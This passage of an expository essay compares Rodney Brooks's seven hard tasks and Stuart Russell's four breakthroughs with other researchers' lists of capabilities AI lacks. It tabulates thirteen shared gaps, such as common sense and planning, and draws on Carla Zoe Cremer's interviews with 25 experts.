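Sutton described Oak at a conference that same month. According to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), he complained that others were building world models as low-level physics simulators. He thought a model should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?", which is close to the example he and Barto had used to introduce options. He admitted that nobody could build Oak yet, and said human-level AI might take another five, ten or even twenty years.

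## Rodney Brooks's seven hard tasks and Stuart Russell's breakthroughs

While Sutton and Barto listed unsolved problems in learning, Brooks started from jobs that people might want a machine to do. *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* describes two. In the first, a robot cares for an old man called Rodney in his own home for ten or twenty years, at first by reaching things on high shelves and eventually by helping him out of bed. In the second, a software-only planner designs a hospital's dialysis ward as if nobody had ever built one. Brooks wanted these jobs to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because "stupid chat bots" had done well at it.

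Both machines would need abilities that AI hardly had in 2018. Brooks arranged his seven examples roughly from the concrete to the speculative.

### The seven tasks

**Real perception.** Brooks argued that computer vision was not solved, though many people thought it was because deep learning had become so good at labelling photographs. In his example, a vision system for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with a few strips of black and white tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. A person wouldn't make this mistake, if only because stop signs are red. But the light that reaches a camera from a red object varies with the lighting, and the pixels may not be red. People see a steady colour because their visual system corrects for shadows and neighbouring colours. Brooks thought people had perhaps a hundred such tricks, and that networks would not learn this one from labelled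 pictures. The care robot would need to recognise colours this way if Rodney forgot a word and asked for "that red one, over there".

**Real manipulation.** Brooks could pull his car keys out of his pocket without looking. The robot arm he programmed at Stanford in 1977 had two parallel fingers that slid together and apart, and 40 years later his company was selling a hand of the same basic design. In warehouses, robots brought the shelves to people, who still picked out and packed the items. Robots were even worse at handling floppy things such as cloth. A person using a cheap plastic grabber, with two fingers and no sense of touch at the tips, was more dexterous than any robot hand Brooks knew of, which suggests that much of the problem is controlling the hand rather than building it.

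**Reading a book.** Writers leave out what they expect readers to know, so a machine needs the same common sense to follow them. For example, German uses different verbs for "The telephone is working" and "The electrician is working". Google's and Bing's translators both chose the right verbs, but Brooks considered this a very small piece of common sense, and reading a book requires combining many such pieces. He didn't accept exam results as evidence of understanding. In 1961 a program by James Slagle outperformed students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in first-year calculus, but Brooks was "supremely confident" that no program would complete an MIT degree for another fifty years.

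**Diagnosing and repairing things.** The care robot should at least know whom to call, such as a handyman if a bulb has burned out or the power company if the whole house has no electricity. Brooks knew of no robot that would notice if the roof had blown off. He thought people diagnose faults by running a rough simulation in their heads, which is one use of a world model. Robots had assembled IKEA furniture in demonstrations, but graduate students had unpacked the parts months earlier and rerun the program until it worked. Brooks broke the job into nine steps, starting with noticing the delivery, and said no robot could do any of them in an unfamiliar house without months of preparation.

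**Relating behaviour to maps.** The care robot has to find its way when satellite navigation fails, and judge where Rodney can safely walk. The ward planner has to predict how staff and patients will move around rooms that don't exist yet, and change the design if it works badly. Brooks thought this task was closer to being solved than the others, because video games already simulated movement through imaginary spaces.

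**Writing or debugging a computer program.** Brooks wrote a short routine that reverses a list, replaced all the names in it with single letters, and sent it to two colleagues. One ran it, crashed it repeatedly and guessed that it stepped through a list. The other worked out on paper that it reversed one. When Brooks restored the names, both found it straightforward. Programmers therefore depend on names and comments that make no difference to the computer, and existing debugging programs mostly ignored what the names meant. Brooks thought AI was about as far from understanding code "as it is possible to be". He argued that if any system could understand even this routine, every programmer would already be using it.

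**Bonding with people.** In the 1990s Brooks's student Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robot head that responded to tone of voice and followed movement with its eyes. It understood no English and spoke only nonsense. A visitor who didn't know this still had a fairly coherent conversation with it, showed it his watch, and asked "Am I too close?" when it pulled back. Brooks compared this with how people bond with dogs. Miho Nagasawa and colleagues had found in 2015 that the hormone oxytocin rises in both dogs and their owners when they look into each other's eyes. Brooks thought robots could trigger the same response in people, but was "quite sure" that Kismet's own oxytocin had not risen. Kismet is good evidence that people bond with machines that give simple cues, but not that a machine can return the feeling.

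### Goals based on children's abilities

After describing what was hard, Brooks set four goals for researchers in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*.

| Goal | Example of what the child can do |
|---|---|
| Object recognition of a two-year-old | Recognise a chair unlike any seen before, or see that a rock would do as a seat |
| Language understanding of a four-year-old | Follow a conversation among several people and tell who is talking to whom |
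| Manual dexterity of a six-year-old | Tie shoelaces, eat with chopsticks and pick up a cat safely |
| Social understanding of an eight-year-old | Realise that someone who didn't see a toy move from one box to another will look in the wrong box |

Brooks already had two of these goals in about 2005, when Spinney's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* reported that he was aiming for the dexterity of a six-year-old and the object recognition of a toddler. Deep learning later transformed image recognition, but Brooks didn't think it had met the object recognition goal, which for him meant recognising what an object is for and learning a new kind of object from one example. A two-year-old who has seen a single drawing of a giraffe can recognise a photograph, a stuffed toy or the real animal. Lake and colleagues had asked for much the same ability with handwritten characters.

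Brooks expected researchers to reach the goals sooner if they built some abilities in, which is nearly the opposite of Sutton's advice. He reproduced Marcus's list of ten candidates, which included causality and representations of objects. He also asked enthusiasts for learning whether they would want a network trained on millions of spreadsheets to calculate their pay. Payroll is too easy an example, because it follows exact rules that people have already written down, and nobody has written down the rules for recognising a chair.

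He also wanted machines that could look after themselves. He recalled someone's remark that 200 engineers had supported AlphaGo in its match against Lee Sedol, whose only support was a cup of coffee.

### What a list of tasks can show

Listing tasks is useful mainly because people can check them without first agreeing on a theory. Two researchers might disagree about whether a network has a causal model, but either can give it Brooks's list-reversing routine and see whether it explains the code correctly.

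Brooks gave up part of this advantage by refusing to define tests for his four goals. He refused because success on a particular test, which he called performance, does not guarantee the general ability that people usually infer from it, which he called competence. A student who passes a calculus exam can normally do other things with calculus, but Slagle's program could not. Brooks instead wanted informed people to judge a machine after spending a long time with it and with children of the right age. This makes the goals harder to meet by training for a test, but it also lets people disagree about whether a machine has met them.

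The disadvantage is that a failure doesn't reveal its cause. A robot that drops a light bulb may have seen it badly, gripped it badly or planned the movement badly. On dexterity, Brooks admitted that if he knew what would bring significant progress, he would have tried it long ago. He did suggest that machines fail at reading because they lack common sense, and at diagnosis because they lack a mental simulation.

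In his first essay, Brooks also compared the strengths and weaknesses of whole approaches to AI. Neural networks were best at getting meaningful symbols out of images but terrible at spatial understanding. Symbolic programs could pass results from one part of a system to another but had little success with perception. He did not explain how to combine the strengths of the approaches.

Success can tell us just as little about how a machine does a task. Brooks thought programmers reason about code partly with spatial models and mental simulation, but a machine that closed his sixth gap might use neither.

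### Russell's four breakthroughs

Russell imagined the leading experts in AI combining all their best ideas in one system, with unlimited resources. He expected it to fail in the real world because it would not understand what was going on or be able to predict the results of its own actions. He thought more computing power would only produce "the wrong answer more quickly". Asking how the system would fail led him to four missing breakthroughs, which are much closer to mechanisms than Brooks's tasks are.

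#### Language and common sense

More than a hundred billion people have lived, and language carries much of what they learned. Russell thought a machine would have to be able to read, because rediscovering all this from raw sensory data would be impractical. But a machine needs knowledge to understand what it reads, and most of that knowledge has to come from reading.

NELL, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to break out of this circle. Between 2010 and 2018 it collected more than 120 million beliefs from English text on the web, but was confident in only 3% of them. People had to keep removing mistakes, such as the belief that Nepal is also known as the United States. Each mistake made the next text harder to read correctly. Russell suspected that no single discovery would reverse this spiral, though adding more knowledge by hand and handling uncertainty better might.

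In an interview for Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*, Russell proposed testing whether a machine could read a chemistry textbook and then solve exam problems, showing how it derived each answer. This is close to Brooks's task of reading a book. Requiring the derivations partly meets Brooks's objection to exams, since a right answer reached in the wrong way would not count.

#### Cumulative learning of concepts and theories

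Russell argued that no system could go in one step from raw data to a discovery such as the detection of gravitational waves. It would have to build on what it already knew. When detectors picked up waves from two merging black holes in September 2015, physicists recognised the signal because they had calculated its shape from Einstein's theory, which itself depended on concepts developed over centuries, such as mass and force.

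He thought machines lacked two abilities this requires. One is choosing what to take into account. A model of traffic on San Francisco's Bay Bridge should include baseball games, and a model of gravitational waves should not, but in 2019 people usually made that choice for the program. The other is inventing concepts. A robot watching backgammon might notice that players sometimes move three or four pieces instead of one or two. If it invents the concept of "doubles", two dice showing the same number, it can state the rule briefly. Programs could already invent concepts in simple cases, but in a complex science the number of possible new concepts is enormous.

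#### Discovering actions

Russell estimated that doing a PhD takes about a trillion muscle commands. In his interview with Ford, he said that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, could look 20 or 30 steps ahead, which would cover only a few milliseconds of muscle commands. People plan with much larger actions, most of which they inherit from their culture. Buying a plane ticket is one such action today, but in 1910 getting a seat on a plane would have meant research, letters and negotiations with aviation pioneers.

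Existing algorithms could already do this kind of hierarchical planning if people supplied the large actions and explained how to break them down, but machines had no way to find the actions themselves. Russell's example is standing up. Engineers can train a robot to stand by rewarding it for raising its head, but then the idea of standing came from them. Russell wanted a robot to start out knowing only how to send currents to its motors and to discover that standing up is useful, for example because it can then walk or see over a wall. He considered the discovery of such actions the most important step towards human-level AI. Sutton and Barto called these actions options, and they too wanted agents to choose their own subtasks.

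#### Managing mental activity

A machine also has to decide what to think about and for how long, which is called metareasoning. AlphaGo did this simply, considering millions or billions of continuations for each move and exploring those most likely to improve its decision. Russell estimated that Lee Sedol performed at most a few thousand steps of thought per move, but they were much more varied. A human player may divide the board into regions, set a goal such as keeping a group of stones alive, or rule out a whole class of moves because they ignore a threat. Nobody knew how to coordinate such different kinds of thinking in a machine. The problem is even harder outside a game, where there is almost no limit to what an agent could do next. McCarthy had raised part of this problem under introspection.

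### Four missing pieces or a hundred

Russell could not think of anything else very important that a system with all four abilities would lack, although he said the only way to be sure was to build it. Brooks thought at least a hundred things were missing. Their numbers differed partly because Brooks counted smaller pieces. He might count colour constancy as one missing piece, while Russell's "language and common sense" could cover dozens.

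They also disagreed about what belonged on a list. Russell agreed with Brooks that dexterity was the hardest physical ability for a household robot, and quoted the roboticist Stefanie Tellex: "Most robots can't pick up most objects most of the time." But he expected researchers to solve the core problems of robotic picking "probably within a decade", helped by 3D printing, reinforcement learning and the money in warehouses. He therefore left dexterity off his list of conceptual breakthroughs.

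### Sudden or slow

Russell drew a lesson from Rutherford and Szilard that breakthroughs can come suddenly, and he applied it to discovering actions, the most important item on his list. He wrote that an advance there could come at "any moment" if someone combined existing ideas in the right way. He took some comfort in the number of breakthroughs still missing, because if AI had needed only one, it might have arrived before anyone was ready. He guessed that superintelligent AI was about eighty years away, which he described as more conservative than the typical researcher's estimate.

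Brooks also used an example from physics, but one in which progress was slow. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them 99 years later. Brooks expected human-level AI to be harder than that. Neither example helps much in forecasting AI, because each author could pick a case that suited his view. But they show that people can agree that ideas are missing and still disagree by centuries about how long it will take to find them.

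Russell made a stronger claim to Ford, that these breakthroughs "have nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines". He said that to build a factory, deep learning would need billions of examples of factories under construction, which don't exist, so a machine would have to plan and reason about the building instead. This rules out learning the job by copying earlier cases, but a machine could still learn to plan and reason from a large amount of other data, such as text. Russell's claim about data could therefore be right or wrong independently of his warning about surprise.

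### Why has the light gone out?

The two lists differ in practice. Suppose, for example, that a care robot has to find out why Rodney's hall light won't come on and fix it.

| Step | Brooks's tasks | Russell's breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| See that the light is off when it should be on | Perception | None directly |
| Think of likely causes | Diagnosis | Common sense |
| Decide which cause to check first | Diagnosis | Managing mental activity |
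| Go to the next room and try a lamp there | Maps | Discovering actions, unless someone has already taught the robot this check |
| Read the labels in the fuse box | Reading | Language |
| Unscrew the old bulb and fit a new one | Manipulation | None for the grip itself |
| Keep Rodney calm in the dark | Bonding | Language, in part |
| Use what it has learned when another light fails | None directly | Cumulative learning |

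The job involves all of Brooks's tasks except programming, and all four of Russell's breakthroughs. Diagnosis is where the difference between them is clearest. Imagine that 90% of such failures come from a burnt-out bulb, 8% from a tripped circuit breaker and 2% from a power cut. The robot tries the lamp in the next room, and it doesn't work either. If the hall bulb had burnt out, this would be a coincidence, with a probability of perhaps 1%. With a tripped breaker the probability might be 50%, since the two rooms may share a circuit, and with a power cut it is 100%. Multiplying each cause's starting probability by these figures gives:

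- burnt-out bulb: 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009
- tripped breaker: 0.08 × 0.50 = 0.040
- power cut: 0.02 × 1.00 = 0.020

Dividing each result by their total, 0.069, gives new probabilities of 13%, 58% and 29%. The robot should now check the breaker before it looks for a new bulb.

Any computer can do this arithmetic. The difficult part is knowing that these are the likely causes and that a lamp in another room is relevant. If the robot replaces the bulb anyway, the failure falls under diagnosis on Brooks's list, which doesn't explain it further. Russell's list provides two possible explanations, which would need different remedies. The robot may not know that rooms can share a circuit, or it may know this but not think of it in time. If the robot correctly concludes that the bulb has burnt out but crushes the new one while fitting it, only Brooks's list covers the problem.

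## The gaps that nearly every list named

Brooks and Russell often described the same failure under different headings, and so did the other authors. The table below therefore starts from thirteen problems and marks how far each list covers them, in whatever words. The marks have fixed meanings:

- "named" means that the author described the problem in the heading or explanation of an item, as something machines lacked
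- "implied" means that the author raised it only in the surrounding text or as an example of another problem, or that a machine could not do what an item asks without solving it
- "absent" means neither

The surrounding text is the rest of the essay, article, paper, chapter or book that contains the list. Brooks's list is the seven tasks in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, so a gap that appears only in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* counts as implied.

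| Gap | McCarthy | Lake and colleagues | Marcus | Sutton and Barto | Brooks | Russell | Named | Named or implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Common sense and world models | named | named | named | named | named | named | 6 | 6 |
| 2. Learning that carries over from earlier experience | absent | named | named | named | implied | named | 4 | 5 |
| 3. Planning at several levels | implied | named | named | named | implied | named | 4 | 6 |
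| 4. Cause and effect | implied | named | named | implied | implied | implied | 2 | 6 |
| 5. Compositionality | absent | named | named | implied | named | implied | 3 | 5 |
| 6. Understanding language | absent | implied | named | absent | named | named | 3 | 4 |
| 7. Metareasoning | named | implied | absent | implied | implied | named | 2 | 5 |
| 8. Understanding other minds | implied | named | implied | absent | named | implied | 2 | 5 |
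| 9. Perception and manipulation | absent | implied | implied | absent | named | implied | 1 | 4 |
| 10. Curiosity and self-chosen tasks | absent | implied | absent | named | implied | implied | 1 | 4 |
| 11. Writing programs | absent | absent | absent | absent | named | absent | 1 | 1 |
| 12. Transparency, reliability and safety | implied | implied | named | named | implied | implied | 2 | 6 |
| 13. McCarthy's logical requirements | named | implied | implied | absent | implied | absent | 1 | 4 |

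Three gaps reach the threshold of four "named" marks. If implied gaps counted too, twelve of the thirteen would reach it, all except writing programs. The classes depend only on the "named" column because a reader looking for these problems can find almost any of them in almost any of these texts. Counting implied gaps therefore couldn't separate widely named gaps from contested ones.

Even that column is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The table has 32 "named" marks: three for McCarthy, six for Lake and colleagues, seven for Marcus, five for Sutton and Barto, six for Brooks and five for Russell. If each author's marks were placed on rows at random, about 2.5 rows would have four or more marks on average, close to the actual three. The row for common sense and world models has all six marks, and only about one random table in twenty would have such a row. However, this row is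 also the broadest, which makes a match easier.

### The close calls

Learning and planning would each become contested if they lost one mark, and compositionality and language would each become widely named if they gained one. No other gap would change category by gaining or losing a single mark.

Compositionality has its third mark because Brooks returned to it repeatedly. He wrote that translating even 20 or 30 words can take a "complex composition of little common sense atoms", and that the scraps of common sense in neural networks didn't combine like this. Russell's case is debatable. He wanted machines to invent new concepts and build large actions out of small ones, which certainly involves composition, but his complaint was that machines could not find the new concepts and actions, not that they failed to understand new combinations of familiar ones.

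A list can use the word "language" without naming natural language as a gap. McCarthy's second item is an adequate language, but he meant a notation for a machine's knowledge, so his list is marked "absent" for language. Lake and colleagues wrote that machines lagged "strikingly" in natural language but left it off their list. Counting that remark would make language a widely named gap.

The count for cause and effect depends on how broadly the row is defined. Here it means distinguishing causation from correlation, a problem that only Lake's team and Marcus named. McCarthy wanted machines to know what actions do, and Sutton and Barto wanted agents to predict the consequences of their actions. A broader definition would include both and make the gap widely named, but it would also count the same passages twice, because the world-model row already covers predicting the results of actions.

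Researchers also sometimes used the same failure as evidence of different gaps. Marcus and Brooks both cited the altered stop sign that a vision system misread, Marcus to show that people can't fully trust deep learning and Brooks to show that perception was unsolved.

Some marks in the other rows are debatable, but changing them would not move a row to a different class. Lake's team wrote that "metacognitive processes" supervise how people combine planning with habit, which comes close to naming metareasoning. Marcus mentioned that readers infer a character's intentions from indirect dialogue, but he used this as an example of inference from text, not of understanding minds. Brooks asked whether people and robots could have "true empathy for each other", which is enough for a "named" mark, although most of that item is about how easily people bond with machines.

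Even McCarthy's logical requirements have partial matches on other lists. Lake and colleagues listed variants of Go in which the first player to capture a stone wins, or four people play at once. A skilled player can adapt to such a rule without relearning the game, much as McCarthy wanted a program to take in a new fact about the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Marcus noted that it isn't straightforward to give a network a statement such as "dogs have four legs", which people accept although some dogs have three. McCarthy had developed nonmonotonic reasoning for statements like this.

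### What the authors meant by common sense

The first row combines common-sense knowledge with the ability to predict what will happen, which may be why it has six marks. Either half would still be widely named by itself. Everyone except Sutton and Barto named common-sense knowledge. McCarthy, Lake's team, Sutton and Barto, and Brooks named prediction, and Marcus and Russell implied it.

The authors still had different things in mind.

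| List | What machines lacked | Where it might come from |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | Facts about the everyday world, including what actions do | People write the facts down as sentences |
| Lake and colleagues | A young child's grasp of objects and people | Designers build it in, or the machine learns it early |
| Marcus | Easy inferences that draw on very different kinds of knowledge | Other tools alongside deep learning |
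| Sutton and Barto | A model of what the agent's own actions lead to | The agent's own experience |
| Brooks | The background knowledge that writers take for granted, and a rough mental simulation | Partly from built-in abilities |
| Russell | The knowledge needed to make sense of a text | Mostly reading, with some knowledge added by hand |

Lake's team hardly used the term "common sense." It appears in their article in a list of human abilities that are still hard to understand computationally, next to creativity and general-purpose reasoning. Comparing the lists by keyword would probably have missed the team's two most distinctive ingredients, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. McCarthy used the term both for a kind of knowledge and for the open-ended situation in which a thinker needs that knowledge.

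Three questions that Brooks quoted from Davis and Marcus show why the differences matter. One is whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. The kind of rough physical simulation that Lake's team favoured could answer this by pushing a thin, hard object into a softer one. The same simulation is little help in deciding whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, because it would first need data on how tall adults and babies are, which is the sort of fact McCarthy wanted in a database. An infant's understanding of objects wouldn't settle the third question, whether a polyester shirt can go in a salad. An infant expects the shirt to keep existing and not to pass through the bowl, but that understanding doesn't cover which materials people eat. Sutton and Barto's agent might find out by trying, if it could sense that the result was bad.

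The six authors agreed that machines didn't understand ordinary events well enough to say what would happen next or what made sense. They didn't all name the same missing component, so a machine could meet one author's demand without meeting another's.

Brooks treated common sense and simulation as separate gaps, though he expected better simulation to contribute to some aspects of common sense. In his view, common sense narrows what is possible to what is plausible, and then to what is probable. Diagnosing a fault also takes simulation, of a kind that is much sloppier than the exact models robots use to predict the forces on an arm and that often relies on metaphor.

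Four of the lists raise the more specific problem of how a machine can tell what is relevant. McCarthy's essay centres on it, Sutton and Barto raised it for learned models, and Russell raised it for scientific theories. Brooks wrote that common sense lets a person or program "prune away irrelevant considerations". If relevance had its own row, it would have four "named" marks and count as widely named. These authors came from different schools and had very different systems in mind, so this is stronger agreement than their shared use of a broad term.

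### Learning faster and learning without forgetting

The closest match between schools in the table is in the second row. Sutton and Barto's second issue was how a system can use experience to acquire "inductive biases", so that it learns later tasks faster. An inductive bias is an assumption that makes a learner prefer one explanation over another when both fit the data. For example, a child who hears the word "pineapple" once assumes that it refers to a kind of fruit, not just to that one object. Lake and colleagues described learning to learn in almost the same way, as adapting the learner's inductive bias while it learns particular tasks. Both also used "representation learning" as a name for this problem or a closely related one.

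Marcus and Russell described related but different problems. Much of Marcus's evidence on transfer came from testing trained systems on slightly different versions of the same task, such as Breakout with the paddle at a new height. A system that failed such a test might still learn the new version quickly, so this evidence is about how widely a learned skill applies rather than how quickly a system learns the next one. Marcus discussed the speed of learning under a separate limit, deep learning's need for large amounts of data. Russell was thinking on a far larger scale, about sciences in which each generation starts from concepts that earlier generations worked out.

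Brooks's mark is "implied" because his example of a child learning what a giraffe is from one picture belongs to his later essay on goals. But several of his tasks also require a robot to cope with places it has never seen. He quoted Alexander Kleiner, a professor who left academic research in 2014 for the robot vacuum company iRobot. Kleiner's published systems had mostly worked in a handful of environments, while iRobot's had to work in millions of homes.

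McCarthy named nothing of this kind. His closest item is elaboration tolerance, which also means adding to what a system knows without starting over, but it concerns new facts that someone states rather than skills or knowledge gained from experience. Accepting it as a match would raise the row's count to five.

The bigger difficulty is that the row covers two abilities, and a program can have one without the other. Suppose a program that knows English learns German in a tenth of the time English took, but can no longer speak English afterwards. It has learned from earlier experience but failed at continual learning, which means continuing to learn without losing what it learned before. Another program might keep its English perfectly and still take as long to learn German as it took to learn English.

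Only Sutton and Barto named the loss of earlier learning as a problem. Russell implied it, because knowledge can't accumulate if each new theory erases the last. Brooks complained that AI systems had no ongoing existence and were "transactional programs that people run when they want something", but he wanted machines that look after themselves, not a solution to forgetting. If the row were split, learning new tasks from less data would keep all four of its marks, while continual learning would have only one and be contested. This matters for judging the machines of 2026, because developers could close one gap without closing the other.

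### Planning at several levels

Planning has as many marks as learning, but its support is weaker because only Russell gave it an item of its own, as the discovery of actions. The other three "named" marks come from explanations of items with different headings.

Sutton and Barto discussed options again when they covered planning with learned models, and noted that very few studies had combined the two. Marcus discussed planning briefly, as part of hierarchical structure, and added that robots generally failed to apply abstract plans in new surroundings.

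Lake and colleagues discussed breaking tasks into smaller goals under compositionality and in their discussion of Frostbite. The game awards points for each active ice floe the player reaches, so the scoring divides building an igloo into smaller goals. Without those points, the deep Q-network would have had to act at random until it happened to build an igloo. People can work out that the igloo is the goal without the points for each floe, and they did far better than the networks of the time at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that gives little feedback along the way. Lake and colleagues mentioned a newer system that could learn such games by combining smaller goals into larger ones, but its designers had first given it explicit representations of the objects and defined the smaller goals in terms of reaching them.

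Lake's team, Russell, and Sutton and Barto described much the same gap. Programs could already use large steps that a person or a scoring system had supplied, but they could not find good ones themselves. Marcus raised a different problem, that a robot might have a suitable plan and still fail to adapt it to new surroundings.

McCarthy and Brooks came less close to naming this gap. McCarthy wrote that human-level intelligence requires reasoning about "strategies of action", several actors and simultaneous events, and that there was "a long way to go". He didn't say that a strategy must have levels. Brooks gave the example of assembling furniture, which clearly needs a plan with parts, including laying out the pieces so that each is within reach at the right time. But he presented it as a job robots couldn't do, not as a planning problem.

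### How independent the lists were

Several of these authors had read one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. Five of the six gaps that Lake's team named are also on Marcus's list, but Marcus and Lake's team had influenced each other. Marcus relied on Lake's work for how few examples people need and for his main evidence on compositionality. Lake's team had already cited Marcus's work from 1998 and his article with Davis on the difficulty of getting networks to generalise to new tasks. Lake, Marcus and Davis also all worked at New York University.

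Brooks borrowed from Marcus more openly. His mention of causality comes from Marcus's list of built-in abilities, so marking cause and effect as "named" by Brooks would partly count Marcus twice.

But much of Brooks's thinking was older. He traced work on common sense back to McCarthy's early paper, and he remembered being impressed in 1977 by WHISPER, a program by Brian Funt, who was then working with McCarthy at Stanford. WHISPER reasoned with diagrams and could simulate the next few seconds of a scene. Brooks's concern with language and with other minds can't have come from Davis and Marcus's 2015 article, because he had set his four goals based on children's abilities long before it was published. Spinney reported two of them in 2005, and CNET's *Sizing up the coming robotics revolution* (2007) quoted all four, including the language understanding of a four-year-old.

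To test how much the borrowing matters, we can exaggerate it by treating Lake's team, Marcus and Brooks as a single source, which leaves four sources.

| Gap | Voices that named it, out of four |
|---|---|
| Common sense and world models | 4 |
| Learning that carries over; planning at several levels | 3 |
| Understanding language; metareasoning; transparency, reliability and safety | 2 |
| Each of the other seven | 1 |

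The three widely named gaps still rank highest when the six lists are combined into four groups. Compositionality drops the most, from three of the six lists to one of the four groups, so the agreement about it came largely from researchers who were reading and citing each other.

Authors who never cited one another may still have drawn on the same systems. Lake's team, Marcus, and Sutton and Barto all discussed DeepMind's Atari player when they argued that networks didn't carry enough over from one task to the next, so their agreement on that gap rests partly on one program and its successors. McCarthy wrote some twenty years before the others and could not have been reacting to deep learning's successes. His agreement with Sutton and Barto on the need to predict what actions do, and to leave out what doesn't matter, is therefore particularly useful evidence.

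### What 25 interviews add

Six lists by prominent authors are a small sample, and none of the authors thought existing methods would be enough. Carla Zoe Cremer's *Deep limitations?* (2021) provides an independent check. Cremer interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 about what might prevent deep learning from producing a system that performs like an average adult on tests of the mental abilities needed for economically useful work.

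Fifteen of the 25 experts worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science. The rest were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. They ranged from PhD students to professors, and most lived in or near London, Oxford, Cambridge or San Francisco. Each conversation lasted 30 minutes to an hour. Cremer asked, among other things, what deep learning would never be able to do and whether the expert saw limitations that others seemed to miss.

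The experts named 40 limitations, ranging from the ease of fooling a network with altered inputs to a lack of conscious perception. Cremer kept each expert's own terms and warned that some of the 40 were probably the same problem under different names. The thirteen rows above match limitations that appear under different names, though some of the matches are debatable. Cremer also chose people for the variety of their arguments and did not report how many of them held each view, so we can't tell from the study which limitations most experts would have named.

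It can show what they argued about. Cremer identified five open questions behind their disagreement:

- whether neural networks form abstract representations effectively
- whether their ability to generalise is a reason for optimism
- whether deep learning can build causal models that explain its surroundings, and whether it needs to
- whether long-term, hierarchical planning will emerge if a network trains in complex enough environments
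- whether a system has to learn by intervening in a complex, real environment

Planning closely matches the third row of the table, and generalisation overlaps with the second. Causal models of the surroundings belong partly with world models and partly with cause and effect. Intervening is also a way to find out what causes what, so two of the five questions relate to cause and effect, which only two of the six lists named. That low count may understate how important researchers thought cause and effect was. None of the five questions is specifically about language or common sense, although both could come up under several of them.

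Optimists and pessimists often pointed to the same weakness but drew different conclusions. Pessimists took deep learning's trouble with grammar, for example, as a sign that some essential insight was missing. Optimists replied that deep learning could master grammar eventually, or that intelligence didn't require it. They thought that reasoning and planning might appear as networks grew, and that researchers might already have all the basic ideas. One said that existing techniques would certainly work "given evolutionary amounts of compute". The pessimists, one of whom called the optimists' position "blind faith unsupported by facts", doubted that scaling was feasible or efficient, because each new ability seemed to need a disproportionate amount of extra data.

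This pattern is partly a product of Cremer's method, which counted an issue as a source of disagreement only if people on both sides had used it to support their case. The study is good evidence that such disputes existed, but not of how common they were compared with disputes in which the two sides cited different issues. One person conducted and classified all the interviews. Cremer also noticed that the experts might be using words such as "abstraction" and "generalisation" in different senses, so some of the disagreement may have been about words, as was some of the agreement on common sense.

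## The gaps that only some lists named, and those that none did

Ten of the table's thirteen gaps are contested, although the authors seldom disputed one another's items. The lists differ mostly because the authors used different methods, knew different machines best, and had different expectations of what would follow once researchers solved some other problem.

### Items that came from a method

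The lack of contexts as objects is the clearest example of a gap that only a logician would have listed. McCarthy wrote that his points about approximate concepts, nonmonotonic reasoning and elaboration tolerance held whether a researcher used logic, human language or some other formalism. He then introduced contexts as an extension of logic, saying that computers need a language with names for contexts if they are to discuss a theory from the outside and also "work within logic". Anyone building a neural network can ignore that requirement, although the underlying problem is general. If the network mistranslates "He's in the car" because it has lost track of who "he" is, its designer will say that it handles context badly, but won't look for a missing symbol.

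Sutton and Barto's item on self-chosen tasks has a similar origin. In their framework, a prediction task has three parts: the signal to add up, the behaviour to assume and the point at which to stop. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might predict how much charge it will use getting back to its charger. It adds up battery use, assumes that it drives straight there, and stops counting on arrival. If it assumed that it would finish the kitchen first, that would be a different task. In 2018 researchers usually filled in all three parts by hand, so anyone working this way would soon ask whether the agent could do it instead. The choice was less visible elsewhere in AI, where a network that sorts photographs, for example, gets its task from the labels.

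Marcus also raised the idea. He described his daughter climbing through the opening between the seat and back of a chair, and wrote that major progress "might quickly follow" if machines could set their own goals and solve such problems. He put this among his suggestions for research rather than his ten limits. The table marks him "absent" in this row, but by its definitions he should be marked "implied". That correction raises the combined count to five and leaves the gap contested.

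### Items that came from particular machines

Brooks, who had worked with robot hands for four decades, listed manipulation as a gap. He had two machines in mind, a hospital planner and a care robot, and wrote that robots' failure with floppy things, including "humans to be put to bed", was all right for the planner but a big problem for the care robot. He also said he grimaced whenever researchers showed off a new robot hand with a person holding its wrist, because the person is then supplying much of the skill. People who work with theorem provers or photographs aren't reminded of this problem every day. Whether they overlooked something depends on whether human-level intelligence includes the use of hands, and there is no common answer across the six lists.

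Fast inference, the last ingredient named by Lake's team, has no row of its own, but it too reflects the kind of programs the team built. Those programs search for a model that explains the data, and the number of candidates grows very quickly. If a library contains 20 pen movements and a character takes nine of them, there are 20⁹, or 512 billion, possible sequences. Lake and colleagues admitted that even finding one highly probable program was often intractable. A trained network avoids this search because it produces its answer in a single pass through its layers. People seem to narrow the search by using the form of the question. Anyone who hears "Where is the deepest point in the Pacific?" knows that the answer is a place on a map, even if they don't know which one.

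The same difference helps explain the row for metareasoning. McCarthy and Russell, who named it, had both worked on programs that search through many possible steps, so the order of the steps mattered to them. The image networks that Marcus criticised did a fixed amount of computation for each picture, so there was no need to manage computing time. In contrast, McCarthy had little reason to list compositionality, because logic already builds every sentence from reusable parts.

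### Items that others expected to come later

Lake's team left out language because they expected it to grow from their other ingredients. Infants grasp objects and goals before they speak, and the team thought these abilities supplied the building blocks of meaning. They were unsure whether language also needed something new, and their candidates included recursion (putting a phrase inside another of the same kind), reusing symbols by name, and sharing intentions with other people. It might instead need only more of what infants already have. Language also affects the other abilities, since older children can use it to reason about things far beyond their immediate surroundings.

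Russell put language near the beginning, as a machine's main source of knowledge. Each order may suit a different learner. A child knows what a cup is long before it can read, but a machine without a child's experience of objects might have to learn what a cup is from text.

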